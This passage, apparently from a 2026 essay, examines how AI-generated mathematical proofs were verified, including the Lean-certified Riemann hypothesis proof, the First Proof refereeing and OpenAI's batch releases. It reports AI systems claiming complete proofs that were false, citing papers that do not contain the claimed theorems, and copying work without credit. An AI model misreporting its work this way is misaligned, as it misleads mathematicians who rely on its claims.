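where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the divisors add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, while the right side is about 28.3.

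Sutherland used formal proofs of these equivalences to connect Alpöge's theorem to the inequalities. Anyone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore look at a theorem whose statement doesn't mention it, and rely on Lagarias's published proof to get from the inequality back to the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. This replaces trust in a formal definition with trust in a prose proof, and it is reassuring mainly because an error in one is unlikely to match an error in the other. The check is useful because the inequality is simple. Equivalence alone shows little once both statements have been proved, because any two true statements are equivalent. Most open problems have no known reformulation this elementary.

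### Are the authors of the statement the real referees?

Fukui argues that the decisive review now happens before a proof exists. Fukui calls the people who wrote and checked Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and its statement of the Riemann hypothesis the "effective referees" of Alpöge's theorem. Fukui proposes a public registry of open problems, each with an agreed formal statement. Anyone could submit a proof, a kernel would check it, and a comparison tool would confirm that it proved the registered statement.

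This arrangement has advantages over ordinary refereeing. The reviewers read a short statement instead of a long proof, and can spend years checking it. They also don't know who will solve the problem, so the solver's reputation can't influence them. The scrutiny of the zeta function's value at 1 shows that such a review can find a subtle dependence before anyone exploits it.

Fukui limits the proposal to famous problems that mathematicians can state using an existing library, which excludes most of mathematics. Browning and colleagues have written Lean statements for only about a fifth of the papers the *Annals* has published since 2020, and many of the rest involve objects that are hard to define in Lean. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow distinguished a well-known conjecture from an arbitrary theorem in a preprint. Chow thought that even a cooperative author and an average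 referee would find it very hard to make sure that the preprint's Lean theorem matches its prose theorem. Nobody has written a Lean statement of such a theorem in advance, so the author usually supplies one with the proof. Fukui accepts that this statement needs more scrutiny, but referees would provide it through ordinary refereeing after the proof arrives.

To include the Hodge conjecture, a registry would first need experts willing to review 10,000 lines of definitions. They might well agree to do this for such a famous problem, but the review would be substantial mathematical work, and the entry would be only as reliable as that review.

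Other problems have no settled meaning to register. Erdős problem 978 was originally whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, there are infinitely many n such that f(n) is not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. When people tried to formalise the question, they found that it needed extra conditions. If the (k − 2)th power of a single prime divides every value of f, for instance, the answer is trivially no. The revised problem excludes such cases, and also requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. The people formalising it had to help decide what the question should have been, which is more than a referee normally does.

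A correct answer to a problem can also be uninformative. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver could submit "the smallest number with that property" and would then have to prove only that such a number exists. *Formal Conjectures* keeps the answer separate from the proof so that people can see it, but they still have to judge whether it is informative.

Even when a formal statement is written in advance, people can still dispute what the problem is, as happened with Navier–Stokes. After OpenAI's result for the forced version, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) observe in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people have the unforced version in mind. A mathematician could accept every line of the formal statement and still disagree with the institute about which question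 mattered.

The people who write a formal statement don't have the final say on whether it matches the open problem, contrary to what Fukui's comparison with referees suggests. When a conjecture in DeepMind's collection is proved, people inspect its formal statement again. If they find that the proof exploits a mistake in the statement, they correct it and leave the conjecture open, even though the kernel accepted the proof and other people had approved the original wording.

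## How the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 was certified

When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean community was unusually well prepared to check it. Experts had vetted the formal statement before anyone had a proof. According to de Moura, Lean had shipped since October with four additional kernels that anyone could run with a single command. The community certified the proof within about a day, though nobody could yet explain it.

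### What Alpöge released

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments in the code. Alpöge wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. He also claimed a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37, ...

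The note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each point on a curve to bound the number of points. If the polynomial has degree d and vanishes m times at each of N points, then Nm is at most d, so N is at most d/m, and a larger m gives a tighter bound. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times over. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for a substitute, which is a chain of "theta lifts". Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum over primes up to a million needs about a thousand lifts.

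*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the proof, shows where the chain is needed. The argument uses sums over primes of the form

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a constant. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make G(y) swing up and down by an amount that grows like y^0.6, which would eventually break out of that band. Because the swings go both ways, an upper bound on G(y) is enough to rule such a zero out. The proof obtains an upper bound of nearly this strength for certain combinations of these sums, over long ranges of y. That excludes zeros to the right of the critical line, and the symmetry of the zeta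 function then excludes those to the left. The difficult part is the upper bound, and the theta lifts are there to prove it.

Alpöge said he released no prose proof because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. He admitted on 23 November that the figure of more than 250,000 pages in his note was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as saying that he had deliberately made the document as long as possible.

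Anthropic, Alpöge's employer, had handled an earlier result differently. It announced that Claude had raised the known lower bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude had written a paper on that result, and two of the company's mathematicians had studied and validated it and added a concise note for experts. There was also a formal proof. For the full hypothesis, outsiders got only the formal proof.

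### The checks on 20 November

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who is also editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, had finished most of his checks by that evening.

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every module through Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Run the checker nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
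| 21:19 | Run the checker con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the main theorems with a separate file of statements | All five matched |
| About 21:55 | Run the checker lean4lean on every module | All accepted |

Sutherland also listed the axioms, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. Another program compared the project's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies. They were identical byte for byte, which ruled out tampering with the definition of the zeta function.

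*No. 035* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, relays Quanta's account that Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code after Sutherland did. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the same checks as Sutherland and reported no errors. By the next day, dozens of people had built the project and obtained the same exported proof. Maier describes a sandboxed build that produced an identical export, which closed a gap left on the first day.

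Some runs ended without a verdict. The copies of con-leche and con-ron in the latest Lean release could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, though a newer copy of con-leche supported it. The copy of lean4lean in the same release could not read files from the older version of Lean that Alpöge had used. A compatible build of lean4lean stopped at five modules because they exceeded its default limit on computing steps, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these results was a rejection, but someone had to understand the error messages to know that.

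Maier also points out that some of the code skips checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The Collatz "disproof" in July bypassed similar checks. A sound kernel rejects bad proofs even without these checks, and Alpöge's version of Lean was newer than the July fix. But skipping the checks made the agreement of several kernels more important than usual.

Claude helped find and formalise the proof, wrote con-leche, and helped Sutherland run the checks. Someone who suspects that these stages share a weakness can disregard con-leche and still have the results from Lean's own kernel and nanoda, and can rerun both without Claude.

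### The certificate of 21 November

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. In it, the communities certified that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct, and addressed Kevin Buzzard's four questions in order.

The third question was whether the code proves the theorem as stated. To check this, volunteers wrote the Riemann hypothesis in a new file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

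Some of the slower runs had not finished. The communities named Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier says that on the morning of 22 November its run over the full export was still unfinished, as was the part of the Comparator run that replays the proof through kernels. Somebody else's run may have finished, or the communities may have been counting the official kernel's replay of the separate modules, which Sutherland had completed on the first day. The discrepancy hardly affects the case for the proof, since other kernels had already accepted the whole export, but it does show that the communities had to decide how much checking was enough. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the Comparator run, while Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was roughly zero. By late November, according to Fukui, Sutherland's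 page listed six kernels that had accepted the proof.

The main dissent, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), came out about three hours before the certificate. It objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The point about certainty is true, but it would also rule out most long published proofs, including Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The point about responsibility is harder to answer with more computing. Tao noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to talk to about the argument, but by his own account that author had not mastered it.

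### What was certified about the generalisation

The joint certificate covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, although Tao and much of the press called the result a proof of the generalised hypothesis. Fukui describes the release of both results and then the certification without distinguishing between the two results, so a reader could easily think the communities had vouched for both.

Alpöge's code has five main theorems. The first is Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, the second is the same claim in slightly different notation, and the other three concern Dirichlet L-functions. All five compile, depend on the same standard axioms and appear in the export that the kernels accepted. Con-leche matched all five to the separate file of statements.

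Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had published in 2025. Alpöge and Claude wrote the three statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which came with the release. Matching the theorems to these three showed that the code proves those statements, but people still had to check that they were the right ones. This check was small, because Mathlib defines the L-functions and the three statements take up about ten lines. Artificial Wasteland did it only after the release. The generalised hypothesis for these functions therefore also has a machine-checked proof, but the communities' certificate does not cover its statement.

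The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" also causes confusion, because mathematicians often use it for a claim about much broader families of L-functions. Sutherland and Maier both make clear that Alpöge's theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions.

### Where people used judgement

Most of what people did on 20 and 21 November required no mathematical judgement. They used programs to compile the code, list the axioms, compare files and replay the proof, and someone who understood nothing about prime numbers would have got the same results as Sutherland.

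The certification relied on human decisions, but none of them required anyone to follow Alpöge's argument. The mathematical judgements came earlier, when Mathlib's authors and reviewers decided how to define the zeta function and state the hypothesis. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had set out which questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. During the checks, people chose which programs and versions to use and decided that an unsupported definition or a step limit did not count against the proof. While some programs were still running, the communities judged that they had enough evidence to certify it.

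The programs never disagreed, so the case does not show who would have settled a dispute between them. If nanoda had rejected a module that Lean's kernel accepted, a vote among the checkers would not have been enough to decide which was wrong, because lean4lean had once copied a bug from the official kernel. People who understood Lean's rules would have had to examine the disputed definition or step, and their conclusion would have overridden one of the programs.

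### Would an unknown author have received the same attention?

A kernel gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof, but people decide which files to run through it. Fukui, an outsider to mathematics, says we cannot tell from this case whether dozens of people would have lent their machines to an unknown author by the next morning. Maier's account suggests that reputation mattered. He observes that claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. His first reason for treating this one differently is that Alpöge is a serious number theorist, a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic.

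Two earlier claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis were discussed on the Lean community's forum. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, suggested that the community might verify a prose proof that an expert committee in India had endorsed. Patrick Massot replied that the error in it was well known, and Buzzard said that checking it was not the Lean community's job. Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, presented a proof already written in Lean. Logan, a little-known graduate of Montana Tech, reported that it compiled and contained no `sorry`. Forum members pointed out a flaw. They therefore engaged with an unknown author's code after declining to check a prose proof, but these are only two cases, and the prose proof already had a known error.

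Logan's project also had only 17 main modules, so examining it took little effort. Alpöge's had more than ten thousand times as many, and the full comparison needed about 100 gigabytes of memory. The more work and memory a check takes, the more likely people are to rely on the author's reputation when deciding whether to run it.

New checkers have made checking much easier. Once somebody has exported the proof, con-leche can check it in under four minutes on a machine with 64 processing threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. An unknown author who posted an export and a short file of statements would need to persuade only one person with access to such a machine to run the check. Dozens of volunteers would be unlikely to turn up overnight, but a successful first check would give others a good reason to repeat it.

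On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a prose proof of the same hypothesis, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a notice that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft also reached its readers through well-known mathematicians, so it is not evidence that an author without such contacts would get the same treatment.

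Alpöge's case also does not show how reliable the certification process is, because the process received only one proof and accepted it. To learn how often it would accept a bad proof, somebody would have to submit projects of similar size with deliberate faults in their statements or code, and count how many the volunteers caught. The Riemann hypothesis was also a favourable case because its statement was short, famous and already in Mathlib. A day would probably not be enough to certify an obscure theorem whose author supplies the definitions, even if the kernels ran just as fast.

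### Turning the code into an explanation

Mathematicians began trying to explain the proof before the last programs had finished. Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide covers only the zeta function, and in it Rubinstein reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that he does not prove. Similarly, the conclusion of Fukui's theorem about magic squares follows if a missing claim is true. Because the kernels accepted the proof, readers can be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are right as he wrote them.

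On 24 November, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed on Tao's blog a Polymath project, an open online collaboration among many mathematicians. One of its aims is a human-readable proof of the hypothesis and its generalisation.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day. Someone reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would finish it in four days instead of the 600 needed for the original. The release included the warning "No mathematician has read it through". AI agents also wrote a commentary on the compact edition, which no person had refereed when Fukui described it.

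The shorter proof uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the two versions and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions of the statements are equivalent. The line stating the Riemann hypothesis is identical in both versions, so a discrepancy is unlikely.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the argument, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on an average of sums over certain primes, sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz states that the paper does not derive the arithmetic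 estimate on which this bound depends.

Programs have checked the proof's easier half in the same way. *The architecture of the announced proof* records separate kernel checks of two deductions of the hypothesis from the upper bound on the prime sums. Kernels have checked many of the steps that establish the bound, including the long chains of theta lifts, only as part of the complete proof. In early December, a mathematician who wanted to know why the bound holds still had to look in the Lean code.

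## How AI proofs written in ordinary prose are judged

Alpöge's whole proof existed as Lean code, so nobody had to follow the argument to certify it. Many other AI proofs from 2026 came only in prose, or with code that covers only part of the paper. Readers have to judge these arguments themselves, as a journal's referees do, but usually without a human author who can explain a difficult step.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

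First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not yet published. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that OpenAI's chief scientist thought six of the company's ten solutions were probably correct, and that mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. Several solutions from other entrants looked credible until experts read them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

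The second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), followed the procedure of a journal. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help, and gave each one 24 hours to produce solutions of up to 12 pages. They labelled the solutions with random animal names to hide from referees which system had written each one. On 4 and 5 June, 30 referees met at Harvard, three for each problem. Two or three of them read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

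A proof passed if referees judged that it needed no more than minor revisions. Filling a gap counted as a minor revision if the referee would trust another expert to do it without checking the result. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
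|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| B: UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| D: Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

System A has only nine results because a technical fault stopped it from answering Problem 6, and timeouts disrupted some of System D's runs. Altogether, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On Problem 5, about an equation for heat flow with random noise, System A's argument differed from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4.

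Anyone who believed all 39 solutions would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Some failures were easy to spot because the system admitted that its solution was partial. System C's failures were more misleading, perhaps because its prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". For Problem 4, it quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 5, it claimed a complete proof but misquoted a published result as holding for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. The problem was hard precisely because of that difference, and a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

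The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one, with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist quoted in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), said of AI that "it somehow doesn't write in an honest way" and that convincing yourself a proof is right takes a lot of effort.

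Referees already slow down where an argument suddenly becomes less detailed, and that habit still works on AI proofs. But they rarely look up the theorems a paper cites, which is now dangerous because a citation in an AI proof may conceal a missing step. The First Proof referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

### How far the referees agreed

The published summaries describe few disagreements about the verdicts. One referee thought System A's solution to Problem 1 was essentially flawless, and another wanted minor revisions to the wording. The referees argued longer over System A's solution to Problem 8, which relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but debated whether a gap that large called for major revisions or rejection of the solution. The editors rejected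 it. Neither disagreement affected whether a solution passed.

The summaries also mention no case of a referee later reversing a verdict, though first impressions did change. One referee found a step unclear in System B's solution to Problem 2, but further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

This is much better agreement than Inglis and colleagues found when they showed a calculus argument to 109 mathematicians. The First Proof referees were specialists in the subject of each problem, and they had a human solution to compare with. They were also in the same place and could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, so their verdicts were not fully independent. Their agreement also does not show how many errors they all missed, since nobody had planted known errors.

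A pass also required less than acceptance by a journal would. System A's solution to Problem 2 followed parts of a published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line without citing it, and even used the same labels, B, T, D and H. It still received a verdict of minor revisions because the mathematics was right. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have rejected a paper by a human author who did the same.

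### The unit distance conjecture

The referees in First Proof did not know whose work they were reading. In May 2026, a small group of mathematicians checked a far more famous AI proof, this time knowing its source. The proof concerned a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Placing n points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid does slightly better, with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can do essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Refuting this requires a fixed δ > 0 and arrangements of more and more points that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

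An internal OpenAI model found such a family. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a lattice of points in a higher dimension, with symmetries that put many pairs at the same distance, and mapped it down to the plane. OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians to verify the proof. They did so together, without the company's direct involvement. Johnson reports that Noga Alon of Princeton called it a "spectacular solution".

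Sawin then improved the construction. This is better evidence than a reader saying they found no mistake, because it is hard to improve a construction without understanding why it works.

The proof was checked more like Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem than like an ordinary journal submission, except that the company, which hoped the proof was right, chose the first readers. That choice matters little here, because those readers would have hurt their reputations by endorsing a bad proof, and anyone could look for mistakes once it was public. It would matter more for an obscure result that nobody else intended to read. A company can recruit people like Gowers to check a proof of one famous problem, but not proofs of hundreds of lesser ones.

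### What reviewers of "Ten Advances" did and did not check

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results in a single volume of nearly 250 pages. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. People wrote the papers with help from the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the code's description lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", which means that AI agents had reviewed it and human peer review had not begun.

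Human readers still had to compare the formal statements with the papers and judge the prose proofs.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of individual chapters and found that no confirmed error in a main result remained after further scrutiny. They had organised and contributed to the reviews, and they used generative AI in preparing the article, so their assessment is not independent. The article is most useful for its record of how much each reviewer checked. In Chapter 1, for example, one reviewer recalculated the constant ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604 and got the same value as the paper, but did not work through all the estimates behind the theorem. Three of the ten chapters had only one review.

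Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, was the least settled. The conjecture limits the volume of an n-dimensional convex body to (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, or 4.5 in the plane, if the body's centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it. Neither of the chapter's two reviewers confirmed an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class the chapter as "verification incomplete". They rightly refuse to average the two recommendations, because one reviewer's readiness to accept a step does not help another who can't see why it holds.

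If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still supports the theorem. The remaining doubt is whether the published argument is complete, as with Flyspeck and the 1998 papers on the Kepler conjecture.

A reviewer raised a false alarm about the proof in Chapter 6, which concerns repeated quantum games. The proof has a condition on the average probability of losing the remaining rounds, and the reviewer objected that the condition was the wrong way round and would allow a counterexample. But the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. The bar meant "not", so its loss turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the paper, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. If the reviewers had treated a human objection as the final arbiter,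 it would have overruled a proof in which nobody has confirmed an error.

Later research also supports some of the ten results. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about finding the nearest point of a lattice stays hard even if the answer can be too large by a factor of n^(1/400). Zhao Song's preprint raises the exponent to anything below 1/8. If the two papers use matching definitions and assumptions, this stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, so the result would hold even if OpenAI's proof had a gap.

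Follow-up work can also confirm less than it appears to. OpenAI disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture with an infinite family of counterexamples. The conjecture is about when two different groups can give rise to the same algebra of operators. A separate paper by S. Zhou gives one pair of groups as a counterexample, which is enough to show that the conjecture is false, but not that all of OpenAI's counterexamples are correct. Zhou also disclosed help from one of OpenAI's models, so the two results may be less independent than they seem.

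### Uncited earlier work

Within days of the August release, mathematicians complained about credit. OpenAI had initially announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

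One of these results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill space in very high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI's paper presents the argument as OpenAI's own. He called this research misconduct. The other result shows that some group is not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it faithfully in a certain sense. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and colleagues traced the key step of the proof to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019, but Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

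Fournier-Facio was gentler about the mathematicians at OpenAI. He thought they had done their best to attribute ideas correctly in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI changed the claim about a decade without progress, accepted responsibility for the correctness of the results, and promised small updates to the paper.

A kernel would have accepted these proofs with or without the missing citations, because it checks a proof's logic and not the origin of its ideas. Readers found the earlier work because they knew the literature, and in Miller's case because he had written it. Schwartz's uncited paper came to light in the same way, when a referee of the solutions to Problem 2, whose comments made his identity easy to guess, found it "pretty shocking" that older papers on the subject were cited but "mine is not."

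Such a complaint doesn't make the theorem false, but it can change what people conclude from it. If a proof combines two recent ideas, mathematicians had not all been stuck on the problem for a decade, and the papers that introduced those ideas are a good place to start for anyone trying to understand the proof.

### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, which covered 372 problems according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, which illustrates Geist and colleagues' earlier warning that a theorem is only as reliable as the papers it uses.

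It is unclear how many of the 722 papers had Lean code. On 8 October, *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), on the French site Actu Alt Plus, put the number verified in Lean at 162, or 22%. Five weeks later, Buzzard wrote on Xena that about 45% had some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also referred to 290 theorems with code, which is 40% of 722. The dates probably explain part of the difference, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalisations as it obtained them. The counts may also differ in whether they include code that proves only part of a paper. Buzzard's two figures come from the same post, so at least one may be a rough estimate.

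No Lean code states the main theorem of about 435 papers if 45% of the papers have code, or about 470 if the right count of papers with code is 290. These totals combine the papers without any code and the 38 or so whose code omits the main theorem. Either way, people have to judge the main result of at least 60% of the papers by reading prose.

At First Proof, 30 referees needed two days for 39 short solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At the same rate, 450 papers would take nearly 700 days, or about three years of full-time work. No one person could review them all, because they cover many fields. Finding suitable referees is also difficult, and the First Proof organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find 30. OpenAI estimates that the average result took its model the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Reading a proof can therefore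 take several times as long as producing it, even if the paper is as short as a First Proof solution.

The three withdrawals are a poor guide to how many of the other papers are wrong. Three in 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found in one day. The high failure rate at First Proof is also a poor guide, because that test used weaker public models and included every solution they produced, whereas OpenAI could choose which results to release.

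In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, objects that people already considered the problems "solved" on the day of the release. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Nick Katz and Andrew Wiles had such a dialogue over Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's papers list only "OpenAI" as the author, so a sceptic has no particular mathematician to question. The company has published a procedure for correcting errors in the papers, but finding them still takes an expert's time.

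### AI models as reviewers

AI models can review the proofs to make up for the shortage of human readers. An AI grader receives the problem and a proposed proof, sometimes with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and returns a score or the first mistake it finds. Researchers measure how well this works by comparing the AI's scores with those of human experts.

Two collections of human-graded proofs from 2025 made it easier to compare automatic graders with human ones. Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues released the Open Proof Corpus, which contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. They trained a small model on it that judged proofs about as well as the best large model they tested. Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs marked by human graders, whose marks correlated well with the scores from DeepMind's automatic graders.

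Both collections consist largely of competition problems, which have known solutions, but a reviewer of new research has no model answer to compare with. A grader can also achieve a good correlation by ranking most proofs correctly and still miss the mistakes that matter most, such as one false lemma in a fluent proof that it gives full marks.

The 39 First Proof solutions would make a harder test, since their referee reports are public. A useful comparison would have to score right and wrong proofs separately, because a grader that rejected everything would agree with the referees' pass-or-fail verdicts 56% of the time overall and 90% of the time on System D's solutions.

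First Proof contains some evidence about automatic checking. The university teams had built software around their models that, among other things, tried to check citations, but the referees still found many that were missing or wrong. The extra work sometimes improved the results. System A did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every problem it answered, at 27 times the total cost. System B passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost 41 times as much.

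AI reviewers may be more useful for finding errors in a proof than for grading it. One of the referees' objections to System D's solution to Problem 4 required only a simple check. The solution began with two inequalities about the side lengths of a pair of four-dimensional boxes. Multiplying every length by c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. Neither inequality can therefore hold for boxes of every size, because a very large or very small c reverses it. An AI model could look for errors of this kind in every line of a paper, and a person could confirm each one in a minute.

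A specific objection is therefore more useful than a favourable score, because anyone can check it without trusting the reviewer. Readers using AI models found such objections to Masullo's draft within hours. The false alarm over Chapter 6 shows that somebody still has to compare each objection with the original page. Without that comparison, an objection is only the models' opinion, as are Rivin's error rates for published papers.

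An AI model can also review a human paper by formalising it. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how Gauss, a system from the start-up Math, Inc., produced about 120,000 lines of Lean from a paper by Maryna Viazovska and colleagues on packing spheres in 24 dimensions. Lean's kernel, rather than the AI model, then checks each step. The company's systems can also find and correct minor errors in the papers they translate. But they need to report these corrections, or readers will learn that the theorem is true without learning that the published proof had errors.

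### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Two of the failed solutions to Problem 3 at First Proof show that agreement between similar models can mean very little. The problem involves a set of biased coins, each of which comes up heads with probability p and has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, for every choice of weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p.

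Systems B and C, both built on GPT-5.5 Pro, reduced the hard part of this problem to the same two kinds of lemma, one comparing unequal weights with equal ones and the other estimating the probability for equal weights. Both credited the lemmas to papers that do not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to System B's comparison lemma. A slightly weaker version of System C's comparison lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was itself an open problem.

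Systems B and C used similar strategies and supported them with invented citations. If System C had reviewed System B's proof, it might have approved it, but that approval would have added almost no evidence that the proof was correct. Systems that use the same model don't always make the same mistake. System A also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but it avoided both lemmas and passed with a partial answer that contained something new. Reviewing a proof with models from several companies may not catch an error either, since all four of the tools that Toda tried initially accepted Tirole's flawed paper.

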